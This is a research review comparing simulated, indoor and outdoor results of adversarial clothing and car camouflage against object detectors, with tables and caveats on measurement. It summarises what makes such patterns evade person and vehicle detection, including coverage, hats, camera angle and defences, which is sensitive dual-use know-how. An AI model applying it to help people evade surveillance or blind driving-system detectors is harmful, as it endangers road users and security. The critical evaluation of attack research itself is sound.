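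Simulating how the cloth deforms when computing the pattern raised the clothes' success rate against Faster R-CNN in physical test images from 19.27% to 85.94%. Both sets of clothes were printed on fabric, so in this study poor modelling of the cloth's shape was enough to make a pattern fail in most images, even when a printer could reproduce it. No comparable experiment isolates the effect of colour.

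Misplaced panels matter most when a pattern works only as a complete picture. Hu, Huang and colleagues tested this digitally by attaching patterns to people in photographs and measuring YOLOv2's AP, which was 1.000 without a pattern. The whole patch by Thys and colleagues lowered AP to 0.352. When Hu's team tiled that patch like wallpaper and cut pieces from it at random, AP fell only to 0.827, because each piece contained fragments of several copies. Their own texture, designed so that any piece would work, lowered AP to 0.362 with random cuts. A tailor can cut cloth printed with such a texture almost anywhere, but a car texture that places particular shapes on particular panels must be applied more precisely.

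Even well-fitted film leaves some parts of a car bare, such as the windows and wheels. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* found in CARLA simulations that most earlier camouflages were much weaker when the camera was level with the side of the car, and attributed this largely to more of the bare area being visible from there. Bare parts weaken a texture in simulation too, so they widen the sim-to-real gap only when the simulated car was more fully covered than the real one.

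## How well do adversarial clothes work on people outdoors?

Three studies filmed adversarial clothes indoors and outdoors and scored the two settings separately. Outdoors, the targeted detector missed the wearer in roughly 42% to 95% of frames, depending on the garment and the detector. Most of the wearers were within a few metres of the camera, and the studies counted misses in different ways.

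### Folds, turns and arms

Folds hide some parts of a pattern and push others together. Xu and colleagues tracked these changes by printing a checkerboard on a T-shirt and filming people walking in it. Software located the corners of the squares in each frame, which showed how points on the cloth had moved between one frame and another. The team then used a thin plate spline, a formula that bends a flat image smoothly so that chosen points land in chosen places. For a point $p = (\phi, \psi)$, the shift along one axis is

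$$\Delta(p) = a_0 + a_1\phi + a_2\psi + \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\, U(\lVert \hat{p}_i - p \rVert), \qquad U(r) = r^2 \log r$$

where the $\hat{p}_i$ are the checkerboard corners. The terms with $a$ move, stretch or shear the whole pattern, and each $c_i$ adds a local bend around one corner. The optimiser applied distortions of this kind to every draft, so the final pattern had to work on creased cloth. In digital tests against the detector YOLOv2, this raised the ASR from 48% to 74%.

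Turning is harder to deal with. As the wearer turns, a pattern on the chest looks narrower and is partly hidden, then disappears from view. Limbs can also cover it. When Xu's team filmed wearers from one to two metres away, the T-shirt worked in 63% of frames while they ran on the spot, 53% while they crouched and 32% while they sat, a pose that hides more of the shirt. Holding a hand over a large part of the pattern could also make the attack fail.

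### A pattern on the chest

The main physical test of this T-shirt used 24 videos totaling 928 frames. Each video showed two or three people walking, one of them in the adversarial T-shirt, but the paper doesn't give the total number of wearers. The confidence threshold was high, at 0.7, but YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN still each found more than 97% of people in normal clothing, so ordinary misses explain little of the result.

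Xu and colleagues computed the digital score by pasting the pattern onto the shirt in 534 frames of real video, rather than by using a renderer. The video was shot in the same places as the footage used to compute the pattern. A frame counted as a success only if the detector missed the person in the adversarial T-shirt and found the person in normal clothes. The person in normal clothes serves as a control in the same frame and under the same light, which the car tests lack.

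Against YOLOv2, the attack success rate (ASR) was 74% digitally, 64% indoors, 47% outdoors and 59% in "unforeseen" scenes, where both the place and the people were new. Against Faster R-CNN, the rates were 61%, 50%, 42% and 48%, in the same order. The drop from digital to outdoor tests was therefore 27 points for YOLOv2 and 19 for Faster R-CNN. The paper describes the loss as around 10% in all the physical scenarios, which fits only the indoor results.

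The paper's main physical result, 57% against YOLOv2, is also weighted towards indoor footage because it averages over frames. Of the 928 frames, 404 came from a lift and a corridor, and 288 came from a street.

Xu and colleagues suggest that changes in lighting made the street harder, but they did not test this. Unfamiliar surroundings may also have mattered, since they shot training footage in the lift and the corridor but not on the test street. That can't be the whole explanation, because the T-shirt did better in the unforeseen scenes than on the street. When they filmed five new people, the T-shirt's ASR was 65% in a car park and 54% at a busy crossroads. The outdoor ASR for this design ranged from 47% to 65%, depending on the place and the people.

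The weaker T-shirts in the comparison had smaller drops. One that the team computed without the cloth distortions fell from 48% digitally to 36% outdoors, and one printed with the patch by Thys and colleagues fell from 24% to 17%. A small difference between digital and physical results can mean that the pattern had little effect even in the digital test.

The T-shirt worked best when the wearer stood within 4 metres of the camera and turned no more than about 20 degrees away from it. At 30 degrees the attack success rate dropped sharply because part of the pattern was out of view, and beyond 7 metres the camera could not capture the pattern clearly.

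### Covering the whole garment

Printing the patch all over the garment, an obvious remedy, leaves only fragments visible to the camera from most angles. Hu, Huang and colleagues found this weakness in their digital test of tiled patches. They designed their own pattern, AdvTexture, so that any piece of the cloth should work.

To test it, they asked two men and a woman, aged 21 to 26, to turn slowly on the spot 2 metres from a camera. Each wearer did this once in a laboratory and once on a brick walkway. The team took 32 frames from each video, so each garment had 192 frames. Their measure is the mean attack success rate (mASR), which averages the ASR over nine confidence thresholds:

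$$\text{mASR} = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{k=1}^{9} \text{ASR}(k/10)$$

A patch on the chest worked when the wearer faced the camera but became less effective as they turned. Tiled patches had some effect from every direction, but their mean attack success rate (mASR) stayed below 0.5 at almost every angle. Against YOLOv2, the AdvTexture T-shirt had an mASR close to 1.0 from the front and from behind. It was less effective from the side, where the body is narrower and shows less cloth. Its average mASR over all angles was 0.743, compared with 0.087 for a T-shirt in random colours.

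The amount of cloth in view also matters. The mASR was 0.893 for a dress, 0.771 for a T-shirt and 0.287 for a skirt. The T-shirt figure matches the indoor result elsewhere in the paper, so this comparison probably used only indoor frames. The T-shirt's mASR fell from 0.791 to 0.257 when the wearer's distance increased from 1.6 to 7 metres.

The scoring may make AdvTexture look stronger than it is. The team shrank the video frames by half before running YOLOv3, which finds large, medium and small objects in separate branches. The pattern probably works mainly against the branch for medium objects, and the people in the original frames were too large for that branch. The resulting mASR of 0.701 therefore applies to people who appear at medium size. The paper gives no YOLOv3 figure for the original frames.

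The other choice is the IoU cut-off of 0.5. If the detector draws a "person" box around only the wearer's legs, the overlap with the true box may be below 0.5, and the frame then counts as a successful attack even though the detector found a person. In simulations by Hu, Chu and colleagues, AdvTexture's ASR against Faster R-CNN was 99.98% with a cut-off of 0.5, 21.73% with 0.1 and 1.44% with 0.01. The physical tests of AdvTexture all used 0.5, so some of its mASR of 0.930 against Faster R-CNN may come from frames in which the detector drew a badly fitting box on the wearer.

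Hu, Chu and colleagues tested AdvCaT, their T-shirt and trousers that imitate digital camouflage, with the stricter cut-off of 0.1 and a confidence threshold of 0.5. Three people turned in front of a camera 3 metres away and 1.55 metres above the ground, once indoors and once outdoors, which gave 192 frames per outfit. Faster R-CNN missed the wearer in 99.36% of the simulated images and 85.94% of the physical frames. When the outfit had a random camouflage pattern instead, the detector missed the wearer in 0.85% of the simulated images and none of the physical frames, so almost all of the effect comes from the computed pattern.

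The attack success rate was 86.46% indoors (83 of 96 frames) and 85.42% outdoors (82 of 96), a difference of one frame.

This is the best-controlled result for clothing, but the three wearers were all 25 to 27 years old and 175 to 178 cm tall, so the test doesn't show how well the clothes would work on a child or someone much shorter. The pattern sits in slightly different places on a different body, and the same research group later found in simulation that misplacing the pattern makes it less effective.

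The wearer also has to know which detector is in use. In the physical tests of AdvTexture, the T-shirt designed to fool YOLOv2 had an mASR of zero against both Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN. The one designed to fool Faster R-CNN transferred better, with an mASR of 0.900 against RetinaNet and 0.617 against YOLOv2, but only 0.237 against YOLOv3.

### Clothes against defended detectors

The earlier tests used undefended detectors. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, added nine published defences to Faster R-CNN. Some find and blank out suspicious areas of the image, and others change the detector itself. The team made one shirt and one pair of trousers using three versions of the detector: one undefended, one with adversarial training (training on deliberately altered images) and one with a defence that limits unusually strong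 signals inside the network. They then tested the clothes against all nine defences, including seven not used in the optimisation.

Two people, aged 22 to 28 and 178 to 188 cm tall, turned in circles in front of the camera. The confidence and IoU thresholds were both 0.5. The paper doesn't give the number of frames, but every success rate in its main physical table is a multiple of 1/128, which suggests 128 frames for each outfit. It also doesn't say whether the team filmed indoors or outdoors, so these physical tests may not have been outdoors.

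The table shows the undefended detector and five of the defences. The "joint" clothes are those made against three detectors, and the "basic" clothes are another set made only against the undefended one. A low AP or a high ASR means a strong attack.

| Defence | Joint clothes, simulated AP (%) | Joint clothes, physical ASR (%) | Basic clothes, physical ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 96.09 | 96.09 |
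| Adversarial training | 11.08 | 64.84 | 5.47 |
| IDBD (blanks out dense detail) | 0.76 | 69.53 | 25.00 |
| LGS (suppresses sharp changes) | 1.19 | 82.81 | 28.12 |
| Jedi (finds dense detail and paints over it) | 17.24 | 87.50 | 78.91 |
| SAC (finds and removes patches) | 0.60 | 96.09 | 96.09 |

The physical test had no plain or random clothes, which is a weakness because a defence can make a detector worse at finding people in general. In simulation, for example, SAC lowered the detector's AP on people wearing a random texture from 88.52% to 48.46%. For adversarial training, the basic clothes serve as a rough control because they are as conspicuous as the joint clothes. The adversarially trained detector missed people in the basic clothes in only 5.47% of frames, so its 64.84% miss rate with the joint clothes must come almost entirely from the pattern.

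Simulation poorly predicted which defence would work best on real clothes. Jedi had the highest average precision in simulation but the fifth-lowest attack success rate among the nine defences in the physical test. Zhang and colleagues attributed its good simulated score to unrealistic rendering. IDBD seemed nearly useless in simulation but came second on real clothes. SAC had the same physical attack success rate as the undefended detector on each of the study's four outfits, so it apparently detected nothing to remove.

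The joint clothes were again least effective from the side. From straight ahead, the attack success rate (ASR) was above 80% with every defence. When the wearer walked directly towards or away from the camera, the ASR against the undefended detector averaged 99.22% over all distances, but with LGS and one other defence, detection recovered noticeably beyond 6 metres.

### Whole clips, hats and cameras above the wearer

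An ASR over separate frames leaves out something that matters to anyone running a security camera. A detector that misses a person in nine frames out of ten may still raise an alarm on the tenth. Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, optimised a shirt, trousers and hat over whole walking sequences, with a physics-based simulation of the cloth, and scored whole clips. Their main measure, SeqASR, is the share of missed frames in each clip, averaged over the clips:

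$$\text{SeqASR} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\frac{1}{T_v}\sum_{t=1}^{T_v}\mathbb{1}\left[\text{conf}_{v,t} < 0.3 \ \text{or}\ \text{IoU}_{v,t} < 0.1\right]$$

Here $V$ is the number of clips and $T_v$ the number of frames in clip $v$. A stricter measure, the non-detection rate (NDR), counts a clip only if the detector misses the person in every frame.

The simulated test used 2,160 clips and the physical test used 200, filmed both indoors and outdoors. Against YOLOv3, the detector that the team used to compute the texture, SeqASR fell from 94.7% in simulation to 86.2% in the physical test. The NDR fell much further, from 73.6% to 39.6%. The clothes therefore worked in most frames of the physical test, but in about six clips out of ten, YOLOv3 detected the wearer in at least one frame by the paper's criteria.

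The drop also depended on the detector. SeqASR fell by 3.9 points for YOLOX, by 18.1 for SSD and by 28.3 for Deformable DETR, from 91.1% to 62.8%. The clothes were optimised without scores from any of these three detectors, and in simulation they had worked better against Deformable DETR than against YOLOX.

Zhou and colleagues also made three reduced versions of the outfit.

| Version | SeqASR, simulated (%) | SeqASR, physical (%) | NDR, simulated (%) | NDR, physical (%) |
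|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full outfit | 94.7 | 86.2 | 73.6 | 39.6 |
| Optimised frame by frame | 86.1 | 71.3 | 43.1 | 4.2 |
| No hat | 70.9 | 61.7 | 22.2 | 12.5 |
| No cloth simulation | 58.3 | 56.6 | 13.9 | 2.1 |

The hat covers little of the body but added 24.5 points to the physical SeqASR, perhaps because detectors rely heavily on the head. The version without cloth simulation was the worst of the four, even though it lost only 1.7 points between simulation and the physical test. Like the weaker T-shirts, it started from a lower score in simulation, so it had less room to drop.

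These clothes are meant for cameras looking down at the wearer. Zhou and colleagues computed and simulated them with the camera 40 to 70 degrees above the horizontal, and in the physical test they filmed from several heights without precise control of the angle. In simulation, every rival attack scored much higher from 70 degrees than from 40. The weakest, FnFAttack, rose from 7.3% to 52.5%. This is probably because YOLOv3 often misses people from steep angles whatever they wear, since a texture is unlikely to become seven times as effective just because the camera moved up. The comparison includes no ordinary clothes, so it can't confirm this explanation. The new outfit's 87.2% at 40 degrees is more convincing than its 95.7% at 70 degrees, because FnFAttack scored so low at 40.

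Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VFACamou*, designed clothes to evade detection by drone cameras. For their outdoor test, they used a drone to film one person wearing a long-sleeved T-shirt and trousers, in changing poses and at changing distances. They had optimised the texture against Faster R-CNN, and in simulation it had an ASR of 93.02% against that detector, with a confidence threshold of 0.5 and an IoU cut-off of 0.1. Without training on people of several sizes, the simulated ASR was only 58.96%. Against detectors not used in the optimisation, the texture's simulated ASR ranged from 40.32% for YOLOv3 to 95.60% for Mask R-CNN and FCOS.

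Both of these newer papers also tested older designs in their own simulators, and the older designs did badly. AdvCaT had an ASR of 94.53% against YOLOv3 in its designers' simulation, but a SeqASR of 40.8% in Zhou and colleagues' simulation, which used raised cameras. Yan and colleagues tested a design they call AdvCamou, which is probably AdvCaT, and report 3.64% against Faster R-CNN, compared with the 99.36% originally reported. Their simulation used more varied poses and showed people smaller in the image.

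Competing teams have little reason to get the best results from a rival's method, so the true loss may be smaller. Still, a difference of this size suggests that a simulated ASR for clothing applies mainly to the camera positions and poses in that simulation. Physical results also depend on the test setup. AdvCaT's 85% outdoors came from a camera at chest or shoulder height, 3 metres away, so it is weak evidence of how well the clothing would work against a camera on a lamp post.

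### Is the loss outdoors different from the loss indoors?

The table lists the studies that give both a simulated and a physical result for the same design. All values are percentages. A dash means the figure is missing from the paper's main results. Simulated results marked AP can't be compared directly with the physical success rates.

| Study and clothing | Detector | Simulated | Indoors | Outdoors | All physical frames |
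|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, T-shirt | YOLOv2 | 74 | 64 | 47 | 57 |
| Same | Faster R-CNN | 61 | 50 | 42 | 47 |
| Hu and colleagues, AdvTexture T-shirts | YOLOv2 | AP 36.2 | 77.1 | 71.4 | 74.3 |
| Same | YOLOv3 | AP 51.1 | 76.4 | 63.8 | 70.1 |
| Same | Faster R-CNN | AP 41.9 | 91.2 | 94.8 | 93.0 |
| Same | Mask R-CNN | AP 49.2 | 83.2 | 87.8 | 85.5 |
| Hu and colleagues, AdvCaT outfit | Faster R-CNN | 99.36 | 86.46 | 85.42 | 85.94 |
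| Zhang and colleagues, joint clothes | Faster R-CNN, undefended | AP 0.19 | – | – | 96.09 |
| Zhou and colleagues, outfit with hat | YOLOv3 | 94.7 | – | – | 86.2 |

Only the T-shirt and AdvCaT have simulated, indoor and outdoor results in the same measure, so only their losses can be divided between the move from simulation to indoor tests and the move outdoors. AdvCaT's ASR fell 12.9 points from simulation to indoor tests and one more point outdoors. Nearly all of its loss must therefore come from things that indoor and outdoor tests share, such as printing, sewing, the wearers' bodies and the camera. The T-shirt lost 10 points indoors and another 17 on the street against YOLOv2, compared with 11 and another 8 against Faster R-CNN.

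The extra 17 points can't be attributed simply to being outdoors, because the indoor scenes had an advantage from the training footage and the outdoor tests covered only one street. In the AdvTexture tests, the change between settings varied with the detector each T-shirt was made against. When wearers moved from the laboratory to the brick walkway, the mASR fell by 5.7 points for YOLOv2 and 12.6 for YOLOv3, but rose by 3.6 for Faster R-CNN and 4.6 for Mask R-CNN.

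## What can a scale-model car show?

A full-size outdoor test of a vehicle texture is harder to set up than a T-shirt test, which needs only printed cloth and a volunteer. The team needs a car, enough film to cover it and someone who can fit the film, and the car has to be wrapped again for every new texture. In most vehicle papers, researchers therefore print the texture small and stick it on a model. Li, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach*, give "budget and time constraints" as their reason for using an HP colour printer. They cut out the printed pieces and stuck them to 1:24 models of an Audi Q5 to compare five textures.

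The design of scale-model tests is also partly a matter of convention. Suryanto's team followed the test it had used for its earlier method, DTA, and the paper on a later texture, CNCA, followed both tests.

### The tests

Suryanto and colleagues 3D-printed two Tesla Model 3s at 1:10 scale, left one plain and wrapped the other in ACTIVE camouflage. Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *CNCA*, used an image generator to make textures from a written description, and put one on a 1:12 Audi. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a factory-made 1:18 car covered with film. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used 1:24 models.

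| Test | Model | Photographs per texture | Result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suryanto and colleagues, ACTIVE | 1:10 Tesla Model 3 | 240 | YOLOv3 AP@0.5: 90.83 plain, 8.75 camouflaged |
| Lyu and colleagues, CNCA | 1:12 Audi E-Tron | 96 | YOLOv3 AP@0.5: 70.5 plain, 36.3 camouflaged |
| Liu and colleagues | 1:18 factory-made car | Not stated | ASR: 65.71, 72.76 and 70.63 for three groups of detectors |
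| Li and colleagues, FPA | 1:24 Audi Q5 | 100 | YOLOv5 AP@0.5: 99.5 plain, 44.2 camouflaged |
| Liang and colleagues | 1:24 Audi E-Tron | Not stated | Chart only |

Liu and colleagues count an attack as successful when the detector's confidence in the car falls below 50%, but in their account of the physical test they don't report how often this happened with the plain model. This makes their success rates hard to interpret. If the detectors had missed 30% of the plain models, for example, they would have found 70 of every 100 cars without the texture. A 70% success rate would then mean that the texture hid 40 of those 70, or 57%.

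Liang and colleagues write that physical conditions were harder for the attack than simulation, but they show the results only as curves. In CARLA, their texture cut YOLOv3's AP from 90.17% to 2.16%. The AP for a model car could hardly have been lower than that, so almost any change would have made the attack look weaker.

*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* projects camouflage onto model cars instead of printing it. The paper argues that textures computed in a simulator depend on exact geometry, camera positions and lighting, which testers rarely have in the real world, so it designs its camouflage by editing real photographs. The projected camouflage had a 100% success rate on model cars at a scale of about 1:25, but the setting favoured the attack. A projector can only add light, so the surroundings have to be dim, and daylight would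 wash out most of the pattern. Projection also avoids the flaws that ink, film or fitting could introduce.

Even the tests of printed camouflage may not all have been outdoors. Suryanto and colleagues used five "real-world locations" and Li and colleagues used three environments, but neither paper says which were outside.

### When the model shows no gap

On model cars, a texture sometimes keeps its full effect from simulation, even though printing it, cutting it up and photographing it should weaken it. The table covers the detectors that three of the teams ran both in simulation and on model cars. The last two columns show how many points the texture took off AP@0.5.

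| Texture | Detector | Simulation, plain / camouflaged (%) | Model, plain / camouflaged (%) | Drop in simulation | Drop on model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTIVE | YOLOv3 | 85.98 / 22.55 | 90.83 / 8.75 | 63.4 | 82.1 |
| ACTIVE | YOLOv7 | 92.54 / 41.55 | 95.00 / 48.75 | 51.0 | 46.3 |
| CNCA | YOLOv3 | 71.2 / 48.5 | 70.5 / 36.3 | 22.7 | 34.2 |
| FPA | YOLOv5 | 97.9 / 8.8 | 99.5 / 44.2 | 89.1 | 55.3 |
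| FPA | Faster R-CNN | 83.9 / 31.9 | 99.5 / 52.9 | 52.0 | 46.6 |
| FPA | SSD | 84.6 / 17.9 | 93.0 / 26.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| FPA | DETR | 96.9 / 28.6 | 98.5 / 31.5 | 68.3 | 67.0 |

ACTIVE and CNCA both worked better against YOLOv3 on the scale model than in simulation. ACTIVE's simulated figures in the table cover five car types that the team had not used to compute the texture, including a Tesla Model 3. On the Audi e-tron, which the team had used, YOLOv3's simulated AP was 19.52%, still more than twice the 8.75% on the printed Tesla.

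Chance is an unlikely explanation for the YOLOv3 result. Apart from one probable misprint, every figure in ACTIVE's physical results equals a whole number of photographs divided by 240, allowing for rounding. AP takes such values when the detector draws no false boxes that outrank the correct ones, because precision then stays at 1 and AP equals recall. On that reading, YOLOv3 found the plain model in 218 of the 240 photographs and the camouflaged one in 21. YOLOv7 found the camouflaged one in 117. A proportion near one half, measured on 240 independent photographs, is uncertain by about 6 points either way, and these came from only five places. YOLOv7's rise from 41.55% in simulation to 48.75% on the model could therefore be noise. (AP is less stable still in smaller samples, such as CNCA's 96 pictures.)

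The camera angles and distances also differed, but this probably doesn't explain the result. The simulated views went up to 45 degrees above the horizontal, while the photographs of the model stopped at 30. When Liang and colleagues tested ACTIVE in their own CARLA scenes, YOLOv3's AP was 65.19% with the camera level with the car and zero with it at 45 degrees, so leaving out the highest views should have made ACTIVE look weaker on the model. The photographs also left out the farthest simulated distances, from 12.5 to 15 metres, which may have made ACTIVE look slightly stronger.

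The choice of texture may matter more. Suryanto and colleagues computed several versions of ACTIVE, with different weights on smoothness and on matching the background colours, and chose for the scale model the version that gave YOLOv3 the lowest AP. If the simulated comparisons used another version, the scale-model test favoured ACTIVE against YOLOv3 in particular, which would fit the weaker result against YOLOv7.

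A model car may also be easier to hide than a real one. A detector can find a plain model in nearly every photograph and still give it a lower confidence score than a real car, so a smaller drop would take the score below the detection threshold. CNCA's results fit this explanation. The three detectors that did worst on the plain model, with an AP of 62% to 70%, lost 34 to 47 points when the texture was applied. CenterNet and RetinaNet, which scored 84.6% and 91.7% on the plain model, lost only about 22 points each. But other differences among the five detectors could explain this pattern, and ACTIVE's results don't show it.

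A model covered in random colours would help to show how much of the effect comes from the particular pattern, but none of the three teams reports results for one. The rival textures that Li and colleagues tested are a rough substitute. DTA, a colourful mosaic, lowered the four detectors' AP on the Audi by 8 to 26 points. FPA lowered it by 47 to 67 points, so most of its effect must come from its particular pattern.

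The gap between FPA's results in simulation and on the scale model depended heavily on the detector. The texture lost 34 points on the model against YOLOv5, the detector Li and colleagues had optimised it against, but only 5 against Faster R-CNN, 1 against DETR and none against SSD. The optimiser may have found fine adjustments that affected only YOLOv5 and that the printer or camera then blurred. Or the simulated score may have been too high, because the team had drawn the textures with neural renderers and laid the cars over CARLA backgrounds, so they tested FPA against YOLOv5 on images much like those used to optimise it. Whichever explanation is right, it doesn't apply to every texture, since ACTIVE did better on the scale model than in simulation against its own target detector.

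Across the seven rows, the change from simulation to scale model ranges from a gain of 19 points to a loss of 34. An average would hide this spread, and a single model test with one detector could have produced almost any gap within it.

### What scaling preserves

An object's size in a camera image depends on the angle it fills, which is roughly $H/D$ for an object of height $H$ at a distance $D$. Dividing both by 12 leaves the angle unchanged, so a camera 1 metre from a 1:12 model frames it as it would frame the full-size car from 12 metres.

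The model also preserves perspective, for the same reason. If a 4.8-metre car is seen end-on with its near bumper 12 metres away, its far bumper is 16.8 metres away, or 1.4 times as far, and looks smaller by that factor. The 1:12 model is 40 cm long, so when its near bumper is 1 metre away, its far bumper is 1.4 metres away, and the ratio is the same. The pattern therefore narrows towards the back of the model exactly as it would on the car.

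A scale-model car can stand in for a real one only if the tester also scales the camera's height. A lens 1.5 metres above the road corresponds to one 12.5 cm above the ground beside a 1:12 model. Someone who stands a metre from the model and holds a phone at chest height looks down on it at about 50 degrees, which is the view from a lamp post or a drone.

Papers don't always make clear whether a camera distance is the actual distance to the model or the equivalent distance for a full-size car. Suryanto and colleagues give camera distances of 5 to 12.5 metres for their model, which was about 47 cm long. If the phone was actually 12.5 metres away, the model would have looked as small as a full-size car at 125 metres. All five detectors found the plain model in more than 80% of the photographs, which would be surprising at that range without zooming or cropping. The figures are more likely full-size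 equivalents, which would put the phone between 50 cm and 1.25 metres from the model.

### What scaling changes

The lens doesn't shrink with the car, so focus changes. If $A$ is the width of the lens opening, $D$ the distance at which the camera is in focus and $d$ the distance of some other point, that point spreads into a disc with an angular width of about

$$\theta \approx A\left|\frac{1}{D} - \frac{1}{d}\right|$$

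Shrinking both distances by a factor of 12 makes the blur 12 times as wide, although the car fills the same part of the picture. Suppose the camera in the example above focuses on the near bumper, and the software shrinks the photograph to 640 pixels across before running the detector. On a full-frame camera, a 50 mm lens with a 25 mm aperture blurs the far bumper over about 6 pixels for the model and half a pixel for the real car. A phone lens with a 2.4 mm aperture blurs the model's far bumper over about a third of a pixel. Suryanto and colleagues used an iPhone and Li and colleagues a Redmi phone, so focus probably had little effect on their results, though it could matter for a team with a better camera.

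The contrast lost to haze depends on the actual distance between the camera and the car. In fog with a visibility of 50 metres, a car 12 metres away keeps about 39% of its contrast, while a model 1 metre away keeps about 92%, so photographing the model on a foggy day barely tests the effect of fog. On a clear day, haze has a negligible effect at either distance.

The surface doesn't scale either. Gloss depends on the microscopic roughness of the ink and film, which is the same on a car of any size. Larger flaws also stay the same size, so they look bigger on a model. A sheet 0.1 mm thick leaves a step at every cut edge, which on a 1:24 model corresponds to 2.4 mm on the car. 3D-printed layers can leave ridges of about the same height. Reflections differ too, because a real door reflects the sky, the road and nearby buildings, whereas a model reflects the table or pavement it stands on and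 perhaps the phone a few centimetres away.

Everything else in the picture is out of proportion unless the tester builds a miniature street. A 1 cm pebble beside a 1:12 model looks like a 12 cm stone, and a tuft of grass looks like a hedge. Detectors are trained on whole photographs, so the background can affect their confidence that an object is a car. Comparison with a plain model in the same surroundings partly controls for this, but it can't show whether the texture would work as well against a real street.

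### The detail in the print

A pattern printed for a scale model is much coarser, relative to the car's size, than one printed for a full-size car. A sheet printed at 300 dots per inch for a 1:24 model has 300 / 24 = 12.5 dots per inch at the scale of the car, or one dot about every 2 mm. Film printed at the same resolution for the car itself has one every 0.085 mm.

However, the missing detail may never reach the detector. If a picture 640 pixels wide shows 15 metres of street at the car's distance, each pixel covers 23 mm of bodywork, the width of more than 11 of the model's enlarged dots. Printers mix most colours by placing dots of a few inks side by side, so an accurate shade might need a block of four dots by four. At the scale of the car, that block is 8 mm wide, still much less than a pixel covers, so print resolution would begin to matter only in close-ups.

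The texture file often has a lower resolution than the print. Li and colleagues set their texture at 480 by 480 pixels to limit the detail lost in enlarging and printing it. If one side of that image ran the length of a 4.7-metre car, each pixel would be about 1 cm wide on the car and 0.4 mm wide on the model. The model looks sharp, but a full-size wrap from the same file would be visibly blocky at arm's length. A full-size test must either accept the blocks or use invented detail to fill them, as Di and colleagues did. With the added detail, the pattern on the car is no longer quite the one tested on the model.

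### From the model to a real car

Results for the same texture and detector don't carry over reliably even from one scale model to another. The ACTIVE texture reduced YOLOv3's AP to 8.75% on its designers' 1:10 Tesla, but only to 32.83% on the 1:24 model in *R-PGA*. The plain models scored almost the same in both tests. The cars, prints, light and camera angles all differed, and *R-PGA* came from a competing team, so the 24-point gap has several possible causes.

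Comparisons within a single test are more dependable, because the model, printer, camera and locations stay the same. On the Audi Q5, FPA was the strongest texture against all four detectors and RAUCA was second. Both had also done well in simulation. The order below them changed. Against SSD, FCA fell from second place in simulation to fourth on the model, and the drop in AP it caused shrank from 64 points to 22. A poor fit may explain part of this, since FCA's designers had laid out its texture for an Audi e-tron. Li and colleagues were also ranking their own method against its rivals, although they used the same printer and model for all of them.

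A scale-model test can show that a texture works outside a renderer. When YOLOv3 detects a plain model car in 218 photographs and a camouflaged one in only 21, the pattern still works after being printed, applied to curved bodywork and photographed through a real lens. A team can learn this in a few days and discard a texture that fails before paying for a full-size wrap.

A figure from a scale-model test can't be used as an estimate of the effect on a car in traffic. A parked model involves no motion blur, no other vehicles passing in front and no film stretched over a full-size door. The detector's miss rate can also differ before any camouflage is applied. In Di and colleagues' uncamouflaged controls, YOLOv5 missed model cars about eight times as often as real ones.

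## What happened when full-size cars were tested?

Two teams reported tests of adversarial textures on full-size cars in 2026. On a Peugeot 307, the texture raised the miss rate of the worst-affected detector from 3.87% to 17.00%. On an Audi, each of four detectors missed between 42% and 64% of the cars it had found in normal paint. The teams used different kinds of detector and different measures, so the Audi's texture was not necessarily that much better.

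### The Peugeot

Di and colleagues published their test as a preprint in March 2026, without peer review. The texture came from an earlier paper by an overlapping team, *Vehicle robust adversarial texture generation based on data augmentation* (Cai, Di and colleagues, 2025). That team had designed it for a different car, with YOLOv3 as the target detector.

To move the texture to the Peugeot, the team converted each position on the old car's UV map, $u_s$, into a position on the new one, $u_t$:

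$$u_t = D\,S\,u_s + t$$

Here $D$ turns or mirrors a panel, $S$ stretches it independently in each direction, and $t$ slides it into place. The team then rotated and resized each region again before blending the seams. These operations can match a door's length and height but not its outline or curvature, so they crop or bend some of the pattern. Enlarging the design from 1:24 scale also multiplied its area by 576, and the super-resolution network had to fill the extra space.

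The team ran six detectors on the photographs, all using publicly available weights trained on COCO. The values in the table are percentages, except in the last column, which is in percentage points.

| Detector | AP50, plain | AP50, camouflaged | Miss rate, plain | Miss rate, camouflaged | Change in miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 98.80 | 94.06 | 3.87 | 17.00 | +13.13 |
| YOLOv8 | 98.67 | 95.93 | 4.66 | 10.50 | +5.84 |
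| YOLO11 | 99.04 | 97.21 | 4.39 | 7.35 | +2.96 |
| RT-DETR | 99.50 | 98.43 | 0.00 | 2.50 | +2.50 |
| SSD | 99.50 | 98.50 | 14.10 | 12.70 | −1.40 |
| Faster R-CNN | 97.40 | 92.00 | 13.60 | 10.40 | −3.20 |

The miss rate rose for four detectors and fell for two. The falls are probably partly due to the two sets of photographs being taken a week apart. The rises for YOLO11 and RT-DETR are no larger than the fall for Faster R-CNN, so they could have the same cause. The rise for YOLOv8 is somewhat larger and the rise for YOLOv5 is clearly larger, so the evidence that the texture hid the car comes mainly from YOLOv5.

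Across the three YOLO versions, the texture had less effect on each newer one. Di and colleagues link this to the texture having been made to target YOLOv3, which is older than all three. The newer versions don't seem to have resisted it because they detect cars better in general, since all three versions missed about 4% of the plain cars.

Faster R-CNN's AP fell the most even though it missed fewer cars. This can happen when a detector draws false boxes with high confidence, so the film may have caused false detections without hiding the car.

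A "miss" in this test can also mean that the detector found the car but mislabelled it. In some successful attacks, it put a box on the car and labelled it a vase, a skateboard or a suitcase. In others, it labelled the car as a similar object, such as a truck or bus, which a driving system would still have to avoid hitting. The paper doesn't give the share of each kind. In one failed attack shown in the paper, the detector's confidence dropped from 0.90 to 0.74, still far above the threshold of 0.25.

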